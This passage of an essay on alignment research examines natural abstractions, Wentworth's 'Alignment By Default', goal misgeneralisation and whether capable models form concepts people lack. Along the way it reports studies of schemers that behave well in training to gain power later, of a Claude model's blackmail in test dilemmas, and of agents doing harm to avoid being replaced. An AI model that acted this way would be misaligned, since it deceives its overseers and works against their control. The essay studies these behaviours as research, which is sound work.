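The theorem is useful only where natural latents exist, and sometimes none do. An exact natural latent requires some property of X₁ to always equal some property of X₂, so certain combinations of observations must be impossible. For example, if one chunk of gas indicates 10°C, the chance that another indicates 20°C must be practically zero. A reader who reviewed *natural latents the math* calls it an open question which environments and learners give rise to many natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue from intuition, without a proof, that learners with limited capacity will often use them.

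The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the parts in question, and its error terms do not cover disagreement. This idealisation is reasonable for a person and an AI looking at trees, but less so for subjects where the AI predicts much better than people do.

Critics of Wentworth's programme also object that whether something is a natural latent depends on how you divide the world into parts. Suppose that two particles always stay close together, near either the left end or the right end of a box. If the parts are the two positions, "which end" is a natural latent, because either particle reveals it. But you could also describe the particles by their midpoint and the gap between them. The midpoint reveals which end they are at, but the gap doesn't, so "which end" is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth replies that physics determines the division, because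 sensors and causes are local, so the natural parts are small regions of space and time. This rules out many strange descriptions, but physicists routinely use midpoints and gaps, and a capable learner might too.

A more serious difficulty for an argument about goals is that the theorem covers what information a model has, not how the model encodes it. A scrambled message can determine the original completely, even if no computer could unscramble it in a reasonable time. In the same way, an AI's latents might determine a human concept through a function too complicated for researchers or further training to use. Wentworth himself made a similar point when he told AXRP that a system could encrypt all its inputs, decrypt its outputs and perform perfectly with what looks like noise in between. He expects training to favour more robust solutions, which is plausible, but the theorem does not show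 it.

Some familiar concepts also seem to fall outside the definition. "Three" is about as widely shared as a concept can be, but you can't tell from a rug that it is one of three things on the floor. If you take one away, you count two. You could look for "three" across many groups of three things, but somebody would first have to collect those groups by counting. Chairs raise another doubt. Rocking chairs, stools and airline seats are alike mainly in that a person can sit on them, so a learner with no interest in seating people might never group them.

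*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that the literature has too few concrete examples and is too vague about how the mathematics applies to them. This is a fair criticism of a theory meant to cover most human concepts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers. It also lists another mathematical theory of concepts, Sam Eisenstat's "condensation".

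Wentworth originally developed much of the theory to test the hypothesis in experiments, and by 2023 critics worried that no major experiments had followed. He replied that he was still working out the details that an experiment would need to measure. *The Plan*, a 2025 progress report, describes getting feedback instead by checking how the mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems. These checks can show whether the definitions fit temperature or a rotating gear, but not whether a neural network uses the same concepts.

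Wentworth and Lorell cite other researchers' work as evidence about networks, including the discovery of human-interpretable features and the convergence that Huh and colleagues reported. These findings make the hypothesis more plausible, but the research was not designed to test whether a feature that responds to trees, for example, satisfies mediation and redundancy.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* turns the hypothesis into an argument about goals. Wentworth first observes that a model can contain human values without a usable concept of them. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they say and do about right and wrong. The simulation would contain their values, but you couldn't point to them, just as you couldn't point to the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest.

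Researchers have found neural networks trained for prediction in which a single neuron, or a simple direction in the activations, responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, and he expects something similar for human values. To the objection that values are an accidental pile of instincts left by evolution, he replies that trees are also an accidental product of evolution, and "tree" is still a good summary of them. He also thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would form a simple internal concept of human values at about 70%.

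The second half of the argument is about further training. Developers can't supply human values as training data, only something like ratings, which depend partly on what people value and partly on the raters' mistakes, moods and blind spots. A model that fits the ratings as closely as possible will learn to predict the raters, mistakes included. But suppose the ratings are so noisy that human values fit them about as well as anything the model could learn about the raters. If the model already has a simple concept of human values, it can easily score well by using that concept. Wentworth describes this as using "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

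This works only if the data are good enough to single out human values but bad enough that the model can't learn how the raters really behave. Wentworth says that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and that most of the objectives developers actually use probably wouldn't. Developers might still find an objective that does by training on many and keeping the models that seem to behave well. But this process can also select models that only appear to behave well, which Wentworth considers the most likely way for the plan to fail.

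Wentworth put the chance of success at 10% to 20% if a model has a simple concept of human values. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it has one gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He guessed perhaps half that in the long run, when AIs would be designing their successors. These are personal judgements from 2020, but they show that he was much more optimistic that a model would have the right concept than that training would attach the model's goals to it. In the four-step argument about scale, he mostly doubted the steps from concepts to goals.

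A larger model may have a clearer concept of human values, but it is probably also better at working out how its raters behave, which would make the window smaller.

### Values that concern things in a person's own model of the world

In another essay, *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what it would mean for an AI to learn somebody's values. People mainly value things other than their own sensations. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to pretend convincingly. A person has to infer whether a friend is happy, so the friend's happiness is a latent variable in that person's model of the world. Wentworth argues that human values are functions of such latent variables.

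He gives the example of an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. If none of the pictures shows it, people will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. They will rank other worlds lower if a few of the pictures show news reports of mass graves. The AI could infer that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It would have learned what makes people believe a world is good, which is different from what they value.

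An AI can't simply aim for the real state of whatever people care about, because some of those things may not exist. A person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Since there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to their happiness. The AI can adopt the person's model, which is wrong about ghosts, or keep its own, in which the wish has no meaning. Finding the nearest equivalent doesn't settle the matter either, because the person may have strong views about what should become of the wish.

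The work on natural latents is partly an attempt to solve this problem. If "tree" is a natural latent, and an AI predicts forests as a person does and explains how their parts are related, then the AI's latents determine what the person means by "tree". There is no such guarantee for ghosts, and there may be none for happiness, because redundancy requires that you can recover the latent from each part of what you observe, and a forced smile can look just like a real one. People also care about strangers they will never meet, whose happiness leaves no trace in anything they observe. So some of the things people care about most are poor candidates for natural latents, at least relative to what they can see and hear.

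The things people care about are also distinct from how much they care about each one. Wentworth later said he was fairly confident that the things themselves are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields. He was much less confident that human values are a natural abstraction. An AI could share our concepts of pain, freedom and death without having any concept that combines them as we would.

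This matters even for a modest goal such as refusing harmful requests. An AI may represent injury much as a person does, but if an operation saves a singer's life and ruins her voice, whether it harmed her depends on what she values.

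## The view that abstract goals can still be the wrong goals

A language model that has learned what people mean by "harmful" has also learned what they mean by "illegal", "shocking" and "bad for a company's reputation". These concepts are about as general as harm, and each would fit a typical set of refused requests fairly well. If harm is a natural abstraction in the sense of *Alignment By Default*, illegality may well be too. Critics of the hopeful argument about scale can accept that large models have abstract concepts and that training attaches goals to them, but they reject the conclusion that those concepts will be the intended ones.

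The hopeful argument assumes that a model needs few extra parameters to use a concept it already has. Carlsmith examines this assumption in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, which asks whether training is likely to produce *schemers*, models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. A model may need only a kind of pointer to a concept it already understands in order to pursue it. The Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi, which finds beauty in imperfection, may take more of a network to represent than pleasure does, but Carlsmith sees no clear reason why pointing to it should take more. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals, a 50-bit pointer would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, this is a negligible part of a model with a trillion parameters.

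Carlsmith concludes that schemers' goals probably have only a tiny advantage in simplicity. The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to refusal, because pretraining makes it easy to point to the concept of harm but also to the concept of "sounds illicit."

### The refusal example in numbers

One common way to formalise a preference for simple rules is to give a rule that takes c bits to specify a prior weight of 2⁻ᶜ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose that a small model and a large one both learn to refuse harmful requests from English examples, and that the only candidates are the three rules from the earlier refusal example. A list of English words takes the same number of bits to specify in both models. The small model has no concept of harm or of sounding illicit, so a rule that uses either concept would also have to specify it, while the large model can refer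 to the concepts it already has. The bit counts in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Rule | Cost, small model | Share of weight, small model | Cost, large model | Share of weight, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These English words | 10 bits | 95.5% | 10 bits | 2% |
| Harm in any language | 16 bits | 1.5% | 6 bits | 33% |
| Sounds illicit | 15 bits | 3% | 5 bits | 65% |

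The three weights are in the ratio 64 : 1 : 2 in the small model and 1 : 16 : 32 in the large one.

Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that the rule assigns to the training data. All three rules predict every English example correctly, so the multiplier is 1 for each, and the shares stay the same however many examples there are. Scale has moved almost all the weight from the word list to the abstract rules. But "sounds illicit" still has twice the weight of harm, because the descriptions of both became ten bits shorter. Scale might help one more than the other, but you can't tell which just from knowing that large models have abstract concepts.

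If the developers add one refused request in Swahili, they eliminate the word list, but harm has only a third of the weight in both models. It would be more useful to add the nurse's question about a lethal dose, together with a helpful answer. Only the harm rule predicts that answer. The other two rules fit it only if they include an exception, such as "unless a medical professional is asking". If the exception takes 8 bits to encode in the small model, the weights of both wrong rules fall by a factor of 256. The large model already has a concept of a medical professional, so the exception might take only 3 bits, in which case the weights fall by a factor of 8.

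After the English data, adding the nurse's request raises the share on "harm" to about 80% in both models. Nearly all of the remaining 20% is on the word list in the small model and on "sounds illicit" in the large one. So one well-chosen example can shift a model far more than any number of ambiguous ones, but a large model is also better at adjusting a wrong rule to fit new examples.

The formula itself is open to doubt. Carlsmith points out that a rule can be "simple" because it can be written as a short computer program or because it uses few of a network's parameters, and that it isn't certain how strongly training favours either kind of simplicity. If the preference is weaker than 2⁻ᶜ, a difference of a few bits hardly matters, and something else determines which abstract rule the network learns.

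The argument also shouldn't rest on how many rival concepts there are. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against the claim that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals would lead to scheming. In the example, a thousand rivals that need 20 bits each would have much less total weight than a single rival that needs 5. The worry is therefore about a few simple rivals that fit the data.

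### Too literal, too abstract, or about the wrong thing

A model can learn a goal too literally, so that the goal doesn't cover some cases the developers meant it to. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas closely modelled on its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from those dilemmas, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

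A goal can also be too abstract, so that training changes more of a model's behavior than intended. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. The training was presumably meant to make the models kinder without making them more willing to endorse a user's false beliefs. Emergent misalignment, which Nature Asia describes in several leading models, is a more dramatic example of overly broad generalization.

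A goal can be as general as the intended one and still be wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training it had a partner that always knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its reward getting worse with each mistake. "Follow your partner" is no more tied to particular spheres or routes than "visit the spheres in the right order", and it is a sensible rule in many other settings.

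These three errors need different remedies. More varied contexts help with a goal that is too literal, but they can't correct one that is too broad. That requires examples of where the goal shouldn't apply. If the goal is about the wrong thing, the only useful examples are those where the intended concept and the learned one give different answers. Greater abstraction therefore protects against only one of these errors and may make another more likely.

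### Skills that carried over when the goal did not

The agent with the bad partner still moved skilfully around obstacles. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. They count only the failure with the bad partner as goal misgeneralisation, because their definition also requires that the model could still achieve the intended goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. Their best-known agent played the modified version of CoinRun mentioned earlier, in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

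Another of their agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The agent came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In the test, where there were twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

These agents are weak evidence about large language models. A network trained only on CoinRun starts with no concept of a coin, so the intended goal wasn't easy for it to learn. Shah and colleagues give one example that avoids this objection, using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. It surely had some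 concept of a number, but the examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

Greater capability can make such errors worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If its model of reward is biased, a better model of the world only helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

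### What later experiments found

Later work has studied which of the goals that fit its training an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross. Most of the agents were trained on one goal object and then another. They were then given choices between pairs of objects, including new ones. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and an established preference could stop a new one from forming.

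Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Colour and shape are equally general, so which one an agent follows seems to depend on details of the network and the training.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested an ambiguity much closer to the ones that matter for alignment. They gave language models obvious claims marked true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. These examples fit both "is true" and "sounds true". They then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, where the two rules give different answers. Models repeatedly switched between the rules during pretraining, with no steady shift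 towards "is true". Across the study's various tests, larger models followed the deeper rule, such as "is true", more often, but they also switched back and forth on harder tasks. This is some evidence that scale favours the intended concept over a rival, which the example in bits left open, but the preference is unstable.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to that example. Its models assigned trading runs to ships' crews in an invented world. Under that world's charter, each run goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. A dispatcher interested only in profit would pick the cheapest crew. The researchers fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same crew, then tested them on cases where the rules disagreed. In other versions, 164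 of the examples (2%) favoured one rule over the other. The table shows how often models that had read nothing about either rule beforehand chose the charter's crew in the test.

| Model | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 22% | 65% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 43% | 85% | 10% |
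| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 37% | 77% | 5% |

After training on only ambiguous examples, the smallest model nearly always chose the cheapest crew, while the larger models' choices were more evenly divided. Scale weakened the preference for price but did not replace it with a preference for following the charter. The separating examples greatly shifted the choices of every model with at least 12 billion parameters, in either direction, but had almost no effect on the smallest model.

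The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Most come from a single training run. The 27-billion-parameter model's figure was 43%, but it was as low as 26% in versions first trained on less unrelated text. The smallest model also had a slightly different set of separating examples.

### Whether better data and instructions can separate the rivals

A natural reply is that developers can make their training data less ambiguous. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples, as well as shields that protected it from monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept collecting shields even when all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

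Developers can also explain what the examples are supposed to teach. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first then preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. On tests where an AI agent could do harm to avoid being replaced, a similar combination of explanatory documents and examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another.

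Baines and colleagues found that explanations also worked in their invented world, but only when no training examples contradicted them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of test cases if it had read many documents about it before the ambiguous training. When 164 of the 8,192 training examples favoured the cheapest crew, this fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would have missed the change. The documents also had less effect on rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrated, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues expect that leading AI companies have better methods than theirs.

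So developers have to think of the rival rules, correctly label cases that separate them, and also keep out even a small share of examples that point the other way. Intuition may not help much in spotting the rivals. Liu and colleagues trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each affected a wider set of 66. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' activations when they applied the values raised the correlation to 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. No number of labels from one evaluator can separate the intended concept from "what this evaluator would approve", the rival in Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer.

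## The view that capable models will form concepts people lack

Developers can write test cases that distinguish harm from rival concepts they can name, such as "illegal", "shocking" and "what this evaluator would approve". A capable model might also have a superhuman concept, one for which people have no word or idea. If such a concept fit every refused request in the training data, a goal attached to it would pass the same tests as a goal about harm, and nobody would know which cases to add to tell the two apart.

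This worry is compatible with much of the evidence for convergence, because models may become more humanlike as they improve and then less so once they are more capable than people.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Chris Olah, who studies what individual parts of neural networks do, used to illustrate this idea with a graph of how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger described the graph in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), but cautioned that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

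The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, has just one coefficient per input to read. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah thinks they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Olah expects the curve to turn down around human-level performance, as models move on to concepts that are just as crisp but alien to us.

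A linear regression is easy to read because it is short, not because it resembles human thought, so the first stretch of the graph is weak evidence about shared concepts. At the other end, a model could also be understandable without resembling human thought. Hubinger suspects that the final drop appears only because the graph is drawn for a person working without help, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up for longer.

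The explanation for the rise is much the same as Huh and colleagues' capacity argument, but the fall needs a further explanation, since a model could in principle reach human concepts and stay there. One reason is that our concepts suit our own memory, senses and purposes. Wentworth argues that learners summarise the world because their capacity is limited. By that reasoning, a learner with far more capacity can make distinctions that we lack the capacity for. But in 2019 the fall was a conjecture, since Olah's evidence came from image classifiers on the rising part of the curve.

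Whether a model has concepts people lack also depends on what counts as a human concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. A superhuman concept would likewise become a human one as soon as somebody learned it from a machine, and researchers have tried to teach people such concepts in chess.

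### New chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess only by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that explores how the game might continue. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to read many human chess concepts from the network. This result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for a small world whose rules are the same for people and machines.

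In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games on which two versions of the program preferred different moves. One version was 75 Elo rating points stronger, enough to expect about 61% of the points in a match, so their different choices probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

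For each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several worse lines that it considered. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice, and that the network encodes it as a direction v in its activations. If the plan is to bring about more of something, the concept should be more strongly present all along the chosen line:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

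Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation vector after t steps of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality reverses. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (Some further condition has to exclude v = 0, which satisfies every inequality trivially.)

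Schut and colleagues checked the method by using it to find concepts that people had already labelled. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they report that the conditions held in 99% of new cases for concepts such as "bishop" and in 92% for themes from a set of strategy puzzles. Pushing the activations along a theme's direction could also make AlphaZero better at that theme's puzzles, so the directions affected its play rather than merely correlating with it.

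Many of the directions found without labels represented familiar ideas or something that mattered in only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. As the student, they used an earlier training version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. If the concept was useful, the first student should do better on the test. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

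The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857. A concept passed if, for every number of directions, the main directions in AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

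Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. The earlier version of the paper names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were, and each round had about four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

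| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a black pawn to advance to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles at first and two of the four new ones after studying. For another concept, playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying but missed it in a new one afterwards.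 Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to getting the king to safety.

The result is encouraging but tentative. Only four grandmasters took part, and there was no human control group to match the student that studied random positions. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, although they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

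The novelty of the concepts is also debatable. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The researchers count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and much of what they found seems to be of that kind. They trace the differences from human play to how AlphaZero learned. It never acquired the rules of thumb that people learn as beginners. It plays as if its opponent will make no mistakes, whereas people often choose moves that are awkward to answer. Nothing in its training rewards a quick win, so it will play slow plans that a tired human would avoid.

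I think the study is good evidence that a network can have useful concepts that even the best human players don't apply, and weaker evidence that people can learn some of them.

The AlphaZero study does not estimate how many concepts people could never learn, because its teachability filter removed any that even another copy of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. A grandmaster who doubts a strange plan can also play it out and see who wins, but ethics has no comparable test.

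### Vision models compared with people and monkeys

If the curve is right, models should become more like people as they grow more capable, and then less like them. Image classifiers are the best place to look for the decline, because some already match or beat people at labelling photographs.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared networks with people using 1.46 million judgements in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. A network's odd one out was the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Guessing gives 33% agreement, and the maximum is about 67% because people disagree with each other. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph-labelling test, barely predicted its agreement with people (correlation 0.10), and size had essentially no effect.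 The training data and objective mattered much more. Networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed more with people.

A linear adjustment learned from some of the judgements substantially improved agreement on new images. The networks apparently had much of the information that people use but weighted it differently.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, used an online game in which people highlighted the parts of a photograph that they thought identified the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most influenced each network's answer. Agreement increased with accuracy up to a network that captured about half of the variation in the human maps, then dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Some of those relied on background textures or even on labels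 in the picture. But a label is an ordinary concept, so a network can stop working as people do without having any concept that people lack. Patterns that networks use and people can't see would be better evidence of such concepts.

Results from brain recordings are less consistent. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues tested how well 135 networks predicted the activity of neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Networks that classified images more accurately predicted this activity less well. Each monkey saw only 14 images, although at many positions. The 2025 paper found a similar reversal in other recordings, where predictions improved as networks approached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on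 one version of ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

Two larger comparisons found no such fall. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and similarity to brain activity across 594 vision models, though an overall correlation can be positive even if similarity falls among the most accurate models. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 models with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Similarity rose with training computation and then levelled off. More training data helped more than more parameters, and different designs reached similar levels.

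The curve that Gokce and colleagues fitted has the form

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α),

where S is similarity, X is the amount of data, computation or parameters, and the other letters are constants. With A and α positive, S approaches the ceiling E and can never turn down, so the formula itself could not reveal a fall. However, they also checked it against models that they had not used for fitting, including larger ones, and these followed the predicted path. Linsley and colleagues plotted similarity against accuracy and traced the best models at each level, which may account for some of the disagreement. The levelling off now looks well supported, and the fall less so.

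Even where the fall occurs, different training can prevent it. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the image regions that people had highlighted, the networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any standard network did. Gokce and colleagues got moderate gains by training on brain recordings directly. So the divergence seems to depend on what developers train for, rather than being an inevitable result of greater ability.

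### Language models compared with readers and listeners

Most studies of language models use brain scans. Researchers play a story to someone in a scanner, give a model the same text, and fit a linear map from the model's activations to the scans. They then test how well the map predicts scans it was not fitted to.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that similarity tends to grow with size and performance. One study in the review challenges this, because larger models have longer activation vectors, which give the linear map more values to fit with even if the model has learned nothing. When the researchers compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child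 to encounter, were already nearly as similar to the brain as models trained on billions.

A high score may be weak evidence of shared concepts anyway. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The models did well in all three languages, but they did not consistently beat static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The static vector for "kill" is the same whether the sentence is about killing a patient or killing a frozen program. If static vectors predict brain activity about as well as a language model does, a high score can't show that the model counts the same things as harm that people do.

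The clearest sign that language models become less like people as they grow comes from behaviour. Larger models are worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people spend reading each word, according to a 2023 study by Oh and Schuler, cited in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). A plausible reason is that a model trained on far more text than any person has read is better than people at predicting the next word. That would be a difference in knowledge and need not involve any new concept.

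Many of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The studies can test whether resemblance rises as models approach human ability with language, but they provide little evidence about models that exceed it.

### The proofs of 2026

In mathematics, AI has proved things that people had not managed to prove, and experts have followed some of the results. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through and understood an AI system's proof of that conjecture, which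 concerns the limits of quantum computers. If either proof contained a new concept, people have now learned it, much as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026), and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge recalled guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

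The episode shows that people can be certain of a result before they understand why it is true, but not that the proof depends on a superhuman concept. Formal proofs spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, so their length is a poor measure of how unfamiliar their ideas are. Within five days, a version with 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

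A proof can also pass a line-by-line check and still contain a new concept. Every step in a Lean proof follows from explicit definitions, just as every move in AlphaZero's plans is a legal chess move. The grandmasters understood each move but still missed the idea that connected them. Better evidence of a new concept would be an idea in the proof that mathematicians struggle to restate in familiar terms but can use to solve other problems. Researchers could also search the model's activations for such an idea, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding. A proof that nobody can explain would solve a problem without providing that understanding.

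### Whether human text keeps a model's concepts human

AlphaZero trained without any human games, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. This difference is the main reason to expect language models' concepts to stay closer to ours.

Guo and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-7B, trained mostly on English, with Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and design trained mostly on Chinese. They scored how closely each model resembled listeners' brain scans, on a scale where 1 is the best that the noise in the scans allows. LLaMA scored 0.85 for English listeners and 0.50 for Chinese listeners, while Baichuan scored 0.59 for English listeners and 0.85 for Chinese listeners. The two language groups were scanned at different institutions, but that can't easily explain why each model scored higher for speakers of its main training language. Resemblance to people seems to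 depend on the training data, which gives some support to Ramidi and Scharp's argument that humans are the common cause.

Training on human text only loosely ties a model's concepts to human ones, though. The text contains regularities that no writer has noticed, and forming concepts for them can help a model predict text. Freiesleben concludes that neural networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

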